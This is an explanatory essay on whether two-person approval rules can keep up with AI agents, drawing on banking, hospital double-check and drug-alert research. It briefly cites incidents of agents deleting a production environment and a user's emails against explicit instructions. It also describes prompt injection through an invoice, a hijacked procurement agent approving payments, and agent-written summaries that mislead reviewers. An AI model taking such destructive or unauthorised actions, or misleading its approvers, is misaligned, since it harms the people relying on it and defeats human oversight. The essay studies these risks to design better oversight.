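# Dual control and AI agents: can people approve every action?

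## What dual control is, and what it asks of an AI agent

Dual control, also called the two-person rule, requires two authorised people to take part before an act can take effect. Banks apply it to payments, hospitals to some high-risk medicines, and drug manufacturers to critical steps in making a batch. The rule developed for human staff, who each perform perhaps a few dozen sensitive acts a day. Organisations now give some of the same work to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools. One agent can take thousands of actions a day, and it is not obvious that two people can take part in each one, or even who the two people would be.

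Two-person rules began with things that nobody should be able to reach alone. The crew of a nuclear missile silo can launch only if two officers turn their keys together. Banks split the combination of a vault between two employees. Cryptographic keys are protected in much the same way. *Two-Person Integrity*, a text on handling secret communications material, requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles the keys, and two combination locks on their container. All of these acts are rare, and nobody minds if they are slow.

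### One payment under three rules

Suppose a company owes a supplier £40,000. Under plain dual control, the bank holds the money until two of the company's authorised signatories approve the payment. Both may do the same thing, in either order.

Maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle, is the banking form of dual control, and it gives the two people different jobs. A clerk (the maker) enters the payee, account number and amount. Clerks cannot check their own entries, so a colleague (the checker) compares the entry with the invoice and either releases the payment or sends it back.

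Separation of duties is broader than dual control. It divides a process among roles so that no one person can complete it alone. In this company, the employee who adds new suppliers to the books may not enter payments, and a third person reconciles the bank statement at the end of the month. Each may work alone at their own step. Two people never have to look at the same £40,000 together, but a clerk who invents a supplier will still find it hard to pay it. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that extends the idea to computer staff. Under this control, those who administer access should not also administer the audit functions.

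These rules guard against insider fraud and honest error, but in different ways. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* gives the usual reasoning about fraud, that two or more authorised people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone. Some of that protection remains even if the checker is lazy, because a would-be thief does not know which payments the checker will read. Deterrence does not work on honest errors such as a mistyped digit, so the checker has to read the payment to catch them.

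So the rule assumes that the people involved are competent, judge independently and have time to look. NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* calls for at least two authorised persons, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand. A related NIST control on changes to computer systems, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires two qualified individuals who have the skill to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and makes both accountable for it. On independence, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says approval by several parties works only if the reviewers bring different context and make relatively uncorrelated mistakes. These texts don't mention time, but a checker with a few dozen payments a day has enough of it.

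### What NIST's control covers

The most widely used official wording of dual control for computer systems is AC-3(2), in NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. The control is a single sentence that begins "Enforce dual authorization for" and ends with the organisation's own list of "privileged commands and/or other organization-defined actions". In the accompanying discussion, NIST explains that dual authorization reduces the risk from insiders by requiring two authorised individuals to approve a command before it executes. It advises organisations to consider rotating the duty so that the same two people are less likely to collude.

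NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The security company Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces a firmer version, which tells organisations not to require dual authorisation at all in such cases. This caution matters for agents because they are often used for their speed. If a security agent must wait for two people to approve cutting off an intruder, the intruder has more time to act.

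The blank matters more, because the organisation uses it to specify which actions need two people. NIST does not require two people to approve every command, or even every privileged one. It lists its controls on backups and on wiping storage media as related, and in both areas one wrong command can permanently destroy data. An organisation that wrote "every action of every agent" into the blank would be going beyond what AC-3(2) requires.

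### Agents, actions and the search for two persons

An agent works in a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, uses tools to act on its surroundings, observes the result, and starts again (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026). The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into real operations and returns the results to the model. An action is one tool call that reads or changes something, such as opening a file, running a command, or sending a payment. A single instruction from a person, such as "pay this week's invoices", may set off hundreds of actions.

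The harness sits between the model and the tools, so it can hold an action back. Under per-action approval, the agent stops before each action until a person allows it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), places this at one end of a scale. At the next level a person approves significant steps, and at the one after that only critical steps. At the other end, a person only observes and may audit afterwards.

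The case for the strict end is easy to see. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on how agents obtain permission, describes a 2026 incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent deleted a live production environment, and another in which an agent deleted a researcher's emails despite explicit instructions not to. One person with a veto might have stopped either. Dual control requires two people, but the old wording doesn't make clear who they are when an agent does some of the work. Suppose a clerk launches an agent to pay the week's invoices, and the agent prepares the £40,000 transfer. The two people could be identified in three ways.

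With **an agent plus one human**, the agent takes the maker's place and one person checks its work. This is cheap, and it may catch errors reasonably well because the checker is reviewing work they didn't do themselves, but it can fail completely against fraud. A clerk who both instructs the agent and approves its payments can give it a false invoice, click "allow", and complete the theft alone. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability, which keep human staff careful, don't work on an agent. An outsider can also take over the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a scenario in which an attacker gains a procurement agent's broad privileges through one compromised tool. The attacker then approves payments, and the logs look legitimate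 because the approvals came from a trusted agent.

With **an agent plus two humans**, the agent is equipment, like the clerk's keyboard, and two people must approve the transfer. This fits AC-3(2) best because NIST refers there to two "individuals". It also requires twice as much human review.

**One option is to count the person who launched the agent and require a second person.** The clerk counts because the agent acts in the clerk's name, and a colleague approves the transfer. NIST's wording also gives this some support, since the parent control, AC-3, covers "users or processes acting on behalf of users". A dishonest clerk can no longer push a payment through alone, and each action needs only one review. But the clerk approved a task and never saw the transfer. If the agent misreads an invoice, or if hidden instructions in the invoice redirect it, only the colleague has looked at the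 payment, even if the record shows two approvals.

Of the three readings, only the one that requires two humans who both see the action preserves everything dual control is meant to provide. That may not be practical for an organisation, and no official text yet specifies which reading to use. NIST plans versions of its controls for single agents and for systems of several agents, under a project now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (an executive order of September 2026 has US agencies write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence"). As of October 2026, the only detailed outline available covered predictive AI.

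*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that access reviews in finance have already found permissions on agents' accounts that no job role could justify. The access model assumed that the user was a human employee with defined duties. The paper also finds that when one agent hands work to another and the result feeds a credit decision, the audit trail no longer shows clearly who decided.

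### The load

If an agent, or a group of agents, performs 5,000 actions a day and two people each spend 30 seconds reviewing every action, the reviews take 5,000 × 2 × 30 = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 person-hours a day. That is full-time work for more than ten people on eight-hour shifts. If each action needs only one human review, for example because the agent or whoever launched it counts as one of the two parties, the total is about 42 person-hours.

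Thirty seconds is a round number. It is long enough to read a simple command, but hardly long enough to find an invoice and compare an account number. If the company had only two reviewers and each had to check all 5,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, they would each have less than six seconds per action.

Even if the company hires more reviewers, the agent still has to wait for each approval. If both reviewers check an action at the same time and take 30 seconds, an agent that takes one action at a time can complete at most 2,880 actions in 24 hours, even if the agent itself needs no time. To reach 5,000, the company must run several agents in parallel or let some actions through without waiting for approval. IMDA also calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

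Reviewing takes much less time if the organisation fills in the blank in AC-3(2) as NIST intended, by listing the actions that need two people. If that is one action in fifty, the same calculation gives 100 minutes of reviewing a day.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the company finds the 83 hours. The value of the second reviewer then depends on whether the two people miss the same things. Let m be the miss rate, the share of bad actions that a reviewer approves; the catch rate, the share that the reviewer stops, is 1 − m. Let r be the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if one person's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same items. When both have the same miss rate, the probability that both miss a bad action is

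m² + r·m(1 − m)

The term m² is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss. The rest is the covariance of their misses. A miss is a yes-or-no event with probability m, so its variance is m(1 − m), and r sets how much of that variance the reviewers share.

Suppose each reviewer misses one bad action in five, so m = 0.2 (an illustration, not a measured rate). If their misses are independent (r = 0), both miss 4% of bad actions, a fifth of the rate for one person. At r = 0.5, the figure is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. The second reviewer still helps, but far less than the company probably expected when it doubled the staff. When one reviewer has missed a bad action, the other also misses it 20% of the time at r = 0, 60% of the time at r = 0.5, and every time at r = 1, so at r = 1 the second reviewer adds nothing.

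Correlation of this kind is easy to create by accident. Both reviewers may read the same summary, which the agent may have written. If the summary describes a destructive command as harmless, it misleads both of them. A reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved the action also has a reason to check it less carefully. Replacing the people with software does not obviously help. *AI Security Priorities* warns that one AI agent reviewing another gives a weaker guarantee than two separate humans do. Reid and colleagues add that every copy of an agent shares its design flaws.

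The formula also treats the miss rate m as fixed, but a reviewer's attention varies. Suppose the workload doubles each reviewer's miss rate from 0.2 to 0.4, with r still at 0.5. Then 0.16 + 0.12 = 28% of bad actions would get past both tired reviewers, more than the 20% that one fresh reviewer would miss.

### Fatigue, rubber stamps and the approval rate

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate. *Options, Not Clicks* describes how users of agents come to click "Allow" by reflex or grant a blanket permission broader than they intended. The blanket permission is harder to notice afterwards than the reflexive clicks, because the prompts stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) concludes that adding more prompts may therefore make the safety control weaker.

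Rubber-stamping means approving a request without examining it in a way that could have led to refusal. Fatigue is one cause, but a reviewer can also rubber-stamp the first request of the morning because they trust the machine, defer to a senior colleague, or don't know what the command does.

A reviewer's approval rate depends mostly on how many requests deserve refusal, so a rate of 99.5% does not show that the reviewer has stopped reading them. Suppose 25 of the day's 5,000 actions are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 25 and approves 99.5%. A reviewer who refuses 25 requests at random also approves 99.5%, but stops a bad action only about once in eight days. On a day with no bad actions, a perfect reviewer has the same 100% approval rate as one who approves every request without reading it.

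IMDA says that a low rate of rejecting or changing an agent's actions "may signal" rubber-stamping, and that short response times may signal fatigue or too much trust in automation. Both are reasons to look further, though an experienced checker will also be quick with a routine request. An auditor faces the same difficulty when judging a control's operating effectiveness, which means whether it worked as designed throughout the period examined. A complete column of approvals shows that people clicked, but not whether they would have refused a bad request. To test that, Reid and colleagues recommend placing known bad items among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers stop. This seeded test measures the catch rate directly, provided the reviewers cannot tell which items are planted.

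## Second checkers at work: a bank payment and hospital medicines

Knowing how well people check each other helps us judge whether they can check an AI agent. Banks and hospitals both use trained staff as second checkers, working at a pace that suits people. Two cases are unusually well documented. A disputed bank payment went to court, where a judge established what each approver saw and believed. In hospitals, researchers have watched nurses double-check medicines dose by dose.

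### Citibank and the Revlon lenders

In 2016 the cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion for seven years from a large group of lenders. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it intended to pass on about $7.8 million in interest, but it also mistakenly sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money, which repaid all the outstanding principal three years early. *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), by Jesse Furman, the federal judge who tried the resulting lawsuit, describes the error almost minute by minute.

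Five of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in another Revlon loan, and Revlon had agreed to pay all the lenders interest at the same time. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. This would trigger the interest payments, while the principal was meant to go to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank. But Flexcube sent money out by default, so somebody had to override that for the principal.

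Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve the transaction. It adds an approver to maker-checker to review the work of the other two. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

To keep the principal in the bank, the maker had to enter the wash account's number in three fields: FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. Citibank's manual listed all three. He filled in only PRINCIPAL, and he, the checker and the approver all believed that this was enough.

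At 5:45 p.m. the maker emailed the checker for approval, with a note that the principal was going to the wash account. The checker reviewed the transaction, agreed, and sent it to the approver with a similar note. The approver answered, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

When the checker went to release the payment, he saw the warning "Funds will be sent out of the bank" and a prompt to continue, but no amount. He knew that the interest was supposed to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES". A correct entry would presumably have produced the same warning. If the screen had shown a total of about $900 million, he would have had a hard time mistaking it for an interest payment.

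Within about an hour, the maker sent the checker screenshots that listed both $7.8 million in interest and $894 million in principal under "Amount Paid". The maker saw nothing wrong because he thought the larger figure was the transfer to the wash account.

The checker found the error the next morning during a routine reconciliation, which compares the previous day's credits and debits, but nobody suspected the entry. At 10:26 a.m. the approver sent technical support screenshots that he thought showed the right boxes checked, and he warned his team that the wash account function was broken. He learned later that day that two fields were blank, which he had missed even when he went back to the same screen with good reason to look for a mistake.

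Citibank had three approvals but no working check on this error. Each man compared the entry with his own understanding of the software, and all three misunderstood it in the same way. In the joint-miss formula, their correlation on this error was 1, so a fourth approver with the same belief would not have caught it either. The emails didn't help, because each one described in advance what the next person would find. The reconciliation caught the error because it used different information, the amount of money that had actually moved. The checker could see that far too much had gone out without understanding the three fields.

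Some lenders agreed to return the roughly $385 million they had received, according to Choate (2022), a law firm's note on the case. In February 2021 Furman ruled that the others could keep about $500 million, because it paid a debt that Revlon owed and they had no notice of the mistake. In September 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit vacated that judgment, holding that the lenders did have notice and were not yet entitled to repayment (*In Re: Citibank August 11, 2020*, 2022).

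We can't judge from one payment that went wrong how often three approvers succeed. Citibank's parent, Citigroup, had another, similar failure in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). A third employee noticed it an hour and a half after the bank had processed the transaction. No money left the bank, and a spokesperson said that other controls would have stopped it from leaving.

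Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, reports that the bank counted ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and thirteen the year before. A near miss means the bank processed a wrong amount and then recovered it, so the count covers errors that got past whoever checked them and leaves out every payment that a checker sent back. Nobody can calculate a catch rate from it without knowing the total number of errors, which researchers have measured in hospitals.

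### Two nurses and one dose

Children's hospitals around the world have long required a second nurse to check many medicines before a patient receives them. The second nurse can do this in two ways. In an independent check, each nurse compares the drug with the order and works out the dose without knowing what the other found. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, gives an example of priming in *Independent Double Checks* (2019). A nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague expects to see 5 units, and is more likely to see them whether or not they are there. The emails at Citibank primed the checker and the approver in the same way. An agent also primes the person approving its action when it includes its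 own summary of what the action will do in the request.

Between April and September 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. They recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 patients and noted how the nurses carried out each double check. The observers had no access to the medication charts. A reviewer then compared the observers' records with the patients' records to find errors, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

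Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses and explained the procedure step by step, with a flow chart. The nurses nearly always brought in a colleague, so a count of signatures would probably have shown excellent compliance, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. In 3,296 cases (92.5%) one nurse primed the other, and in 231 (6.5%) the check was incomplete or missing.

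The primed checks made little visible difference. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. These counts include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and most such errors do no harm. After adjustment for differences among nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The interval is wide because so few doses went unchecked, and it is consistent with either a worthwhile reduction in errors or a small increase. The 36 independent checks were far too few to show whether independent checking works.

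For another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines, the second check was optional. Nurses asked for one 416 times, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.95. Nearly all of these checks were primed as well, so priming doesn't make a check worthless. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, and perhaps a check is more useful when a nurse asks for it because she is unsure than when the policy requires it. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so nurses may have asked for them when they were already being more careful.

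Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. Across the hospital, this added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost about A$2.7 million a year. At the same pace, one person would need 533 hours to review an agent's 5,000 daily actions. This is not a forecast, because most commands are quicker to check than a syringe, but it shows that the nurses had far more time for each check than a reviewer with thirty seconds per action.

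### Why independent checks turn into primed ones

The nurses in Sydney had a clear policy that two registered nurses must sign for each medicine, so vague instructions don't explain what they did. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, explains primed checking as a practical way to get the second signature. The researchers called the process "performative at best". Staff were short of time and colleagues, and some saw no point in repeating a check when they knew the patient and the dose hadn't changed. One nurse reasoned that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

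That nurse would usually be right, which makes the habit hard to break. An agent that repeats the same kind of action hundreds of times a day gives its reviewer even more reason to think this way.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten these checks and what might help. The causes included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and no second nurse being available. Nurses were also less likely to check when they thought the risk was low. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode-based audits improved adherence in some studies, but only four of the 14 examined such measures. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a documented check may not have been independent, and that many studies count only the documentation.

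In simulations, hospital staff can leave out much of a double check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff preparing an opioid for a simulated patient carried out a median of one of the check's seven items. They checked the dose most often, but only 48% did so. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff made before the double check and could still have corrected. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and still passed it.

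Careful checking is about as hard during a resuscitation as it is anywhere, so the 0% catch rate there can't be applied to a quiet ward. But those 14 cases matter, because a record would show that two people had checked the right thing.

### How much a second nurse catches

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2019) searched for every study that measured double-checking in hospitals. They found 13 and rated only three as good. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no significant association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. No study measured harm to patients. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say two checkers were better than one.

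The question stayed open for so long because the individual studies were hard to interpret. The largest, a 1992 trial on geriatric wards, covered 129,234 doses and found 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 with two nurses and 2.98 with one, or about one fewer recorded error for every 1,160 doses. But the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors, and error rates fell on all the wards during the trial. In a later trial with insulin, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records of the other group. This difference in counting would make double-checking look better even if it had no effect.

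In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* (2019), ISMP objects to the review's conclusion. It points out that six of the 13 studies measured only compliance, and argues that the other seven all found fewer errors with double checks. The second claim slightly overstates the evidence. In one of the seven, as Koyama and colleagues report it, nine of ten errors reached patients when staff used double checks, compared with 16 of 23 with single checks. Those numbers are too small to show which method works better.

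The two sides also read one of the good studies differently. In this 2018 simulation, 43 pairs of nurses had to give a drug that came with a planted wrong-vial error and a planted dose error. Double-checking pairs caught each error more often. Koyama and colleagues are cautious about the result because the sample was small and the two groups handled different drugs, while ISMP treats it as support for double-checking. Both readings are reasonable, since the effect was probably real but its size is very uncertain.

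A newer randomised trial, published in March 2026, provides a more direct answer. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs. Each pair used both single-checking and independent double-checking, in random order, on sets of medicines with deliberately planted errors. There were 640 chances to catch an error.

| Planted errors caught | Single check | Double check |
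|---|---|---|
| 2018 simulation, wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| 2018 simulation, wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| 2026 trial, all nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| 2026 trial, five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| 2026 trial, under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Independent double-checking caught more errors in the 2026 trial but took about five extra minutes per set of medicines. All of the gain came from experienced nurses. Early-career nurses caught slightly fewer errors when double-checking. That drop could be chance, but the researchers also found signs of social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when someone else shares the task. Early-career nurses had a 26% higher detection rate when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

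Even in these conditions, the pairs caught fewer errors than two independent checkers would. A single nurse missed 33.7% of the errors. If two nurses' misses were unrelated, both would miss about 11%, but the pairs missed 22%. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.5, although some of the extra misses must come from nurses who checked less carefully because they had a partner. These nurses followed a protocol designed to keep them independent and knew that researchers were watching, so two people who quickly approve an agent's actions from the same screen will probably do worse.

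### Fewer checks, in better places

ISMP recommends fewer double checks than many hospitals require. It wants them only at the few points where an error would do the most damage, because staff who have to check everything don't have time to check properly. It does not want them for all high-alert medicines (those most likely to cause serious harm when misused), all vulnerable patients or all high-risk tasks. Zhao and colleagues likewise advise hospitals to focus the requirement on higher-risk situations.

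ISMP also advises hospitals to decide what each check is meant to catch. Its example is a chemotherapy dose that depends on the patient's body surface area. A hospital may find that the prescriber, the computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have all calculated the area, but nobody has verified that the patient is due for this drug on this day of the treatment. Another person would add almost nothing by recalculating the area and would be much more useful checking the date.

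Some errors call for a different safeguard. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the drug, dose and patient, but sees a good use for the second nurse in catching a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a mix-up of lines. If a nurse miscalculates a dose, a colleague who does the sum separately will rarely make the same mistake. But a badly designed label that misleads the first nurse can also mislead the second, even when they work independently. The Revlon payment was an error of this second kind, with three fields to fill in, one of them named PRINCIPAL. For such errors, ISMP advises redesigning the system rather than adding a checker.

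The wording of the check matters too. In one simulation that ISMP cites, a second nurse caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that specifically prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identifiers. That is a far bigger gain than the 2026 trial found from adding a second person, and the change takes very little to make. For an agent's payment, the equivalent request would show the account number beside the one on the invoice and ask the reviewer to compare them, instead of asking whether the payment looks right.

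ISMP has weaker evidence for its claim that double checks can detect "up to 95%" of errors, and so could reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The 95% comes from studies of pharmacy dispensing, and the other studies in ISMP's table range from 15% to 100%. At the 77.7% detection rate from the 2026 trial, a 10% error rate would fall to about 2.2%. That is a good result for a few critical medicines, but not enough to make double checks the only safeguard, and ISMP warns against relying on them alone.

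### Prevented errors and deterred thieves

Defenders of second checkers can fairly reply that much of this evidence leaves out successes, because they are less visible than failures. The Revlon payment led to a 105-page judgment, while a payment that a checker sent back the same week would have led to an email at most. Nobody records the thefts that dishonest employees decided not to attempt.

The reply is weak for ordinary errors because good studies do count the successes. The Sydney researchers looked for errors in both checked and unchecked doses. If the second nurses had been preventing a large share of errors, the checked doses would have had a clearly lower error rate. The 2026 trial counted each error the second checkers caught.

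The reply is valid against studies that do rely on reported errors. A cancer centre in Singapore dropped mandatory double checks after staff came to see them as a ritual. It then recorded four errors a year, down from six to eight. The checks may have been useless, or fewer people may have been looking for errors. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian hospitals, has the same problem. It concludes that units detected errors better when they double-checked only high-alert drugs, but a unit that reports more errors may be better at finding them or may make more.

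Rare disasters are harder to study, as Koyama and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a fatal mix-up happens once in 100,000 doses and a second nurse would stop half of them. A study of 5,140 doses would almost certainly contain no such mix-up, and researchers would need millions of doses to see the difference a second nurse makes. We can therefore infer little about the most dangerous medicines from the absence of evidence, and ISMP can reasonably keep double checks for those, but the same argument doesn't justify double checks for vitamins.

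None of these studies measured theft, and none of the three men at Citibank was trying to steal, so we cannot judge from them how well a second checker prevents fraud. A dishonest maker who needs a colleague's approval has to deceive or recruit that colleague, even if the colleague would miss a third of honest errors. A bank whose checkers often miss errors would still be unwise to let one person release payments alone.

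The same goes for a company whose clerk instructs an agent to make payments, since a second person still deters the clerk. But this deterrent can weaken after the second person has approved a few thousand payments without asking a question, because the clerk will then have a good idea of how closely anyone is reading them.

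## Drug-safety alerts that clinicians override

Drug-safety alerts are more like an AI agent's requests for approval than nurses' double checks are. A doctor can dismiss an alert from prescribing software with one click, while a second nurse needs several minutes to check a medicine. Some clinicians receive thousands of these alerts a year, and most are about orders that turn out to be fine.

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both makes bleeding much more likely. When the doctor enters the order, the software uses rules from a drug database to check it against the patient's other medicines, allergies, age and test results. It finds the dangerous pair and shows a warning. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning and go ahead. An alert is a soft warning if the doctor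 can continue with one click, and a hard block if the doctor who receives it cannot override it.

### How often clinicians override

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. They estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), gives an override rate of 90%. Hospitals differ in what triggers an alert, so neither average is a good guide to the rate at any one hospital.

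Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In one study, though, clinicians overrode only 27% of serious overdose warnings. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) still describe pop-up alerts as often ignored.

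### Many overrides are right

A high override rate may reflect poor alerts rather than negligent doctors. Van der Sijs, in a thesis that includes the 2006 review, sets out the steps between an order and its outcome. The software has to recognise a danger. The doctor then has to read the warning, understand it, weigh the risk against the benefit and click the right button. An override is an error if the doctor didn't read the warning, but not if the doctor correctly judged that the patient needs both drugs. Cancelling an order can also be an error, because the patient may then go without a necessary medicine.

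Experts have to read patients' records to tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. Clinicians in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists independently judged 2,448 of the overrides against preset criteria and considered 81.6% appropriate.

Some of those alerts appeared because the software processed the order incorrectly. When a doctor switched a patient from one blood thinner to another, for example, the software treated the old drug as still active and warned against giving both. The hospital had also recently replaced its own software, which staff had tailored over the years, with a commercial product, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

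When patients received the drug after an override, reviewers found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Nearly all of these injuries were only possibly due to the drug, and some were abnormal heart readings, so the study shows an association but not how many people were harmed by inappropriate overrides.

In a three-year study at a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of the overrides studied were appropriate. Reviewers agreed with 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% of overrides of allergy alerts, but with only 2.2% of overrides when the software had suggested a different medicine because of the patient's kidney function. A group of 1,718 outpatient providers in the Boston area overrode 52% of alerts, and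 53% of those overrides were appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*.

The override rate is therefore a poor measure of how well clinicians respond. In the Boston intensive care units, clinicians overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, yet when the pharmacists reviewed overrides of these alerts, they judged 85.7% inappropriate. By contrast, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports a review of 382 alerts for 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode. Only 7.3% were clinically relevant, so overriding nearly all of them would have been appropriate.

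At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, pharmacists review overrides to find the bad ones. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians there overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, and that pharmacists advised a change in 3.2% of the overrides they examined. This second check comes after the doctor's decision and covers only orders that the software has flagged.

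### Volume, repetition and habit

People usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, the medical name for approval fatigue. A 2026 survey of systematic reviews found only one article that defined the term in a way others could apply. The survey proposes defining it as a significant, lasting fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline.

Clinicians may stop responding to alerts because they receive too much information to sort the useful ones from the rest, or because they grow used to an alert and stop noticing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The data covered about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine.

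The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit. At that rate, acceptance would be about a third as high with three extra reminders (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was five percentage points higher.

The number of patients and visits a clinician handled in a year had no measurable effect on acceptance. Acceptance also did not generally decline after a new reminder appeared. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by then.

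This favours overload over habituation, but not decisively. Annual patient numbers don't show whether a clinician was rushed on a particular afternoon. The clinicians were also used to thousands of alerts a year before any of the six reminders appeared, so they may already have stopped paying attention to alerts in general. Another study that Ancker and colleagues cite found habituation, with responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. By contrast, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports no steady decline in acceptance of alerts warning that a patient's genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024.

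Ancker and colleagues could conclude less about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had almost no room to fall. If a clinician overrode a drug alert the first time, the chance of overriding a later repeat for the same patient was 99.9%. Clinicians may have overridden the repeats by reflex, or they may have already considered the alert and sensibly decided against it. The researchers did not review the charts, so they could not tell which.

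### Giving reasons and sorting by severity

Many systems ask clinicians to justify an override, to make them think again and to help the pharmacist who reads the order next. But prescribers at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres rarely entered a justification that a pharmacist could use. Common entries included "no reason provided" and "patient has been taking combination". O'Sullivan and colleagues found that "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons in the studies they reviewed but explained little about why clinicians overrode alerts.

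Sorting alerts by severity is more promising. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions. One centre displayed alerts differently by severity and did not let clinicians override the most severe, while the other displayed all alerts the same way. The study covered 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005.

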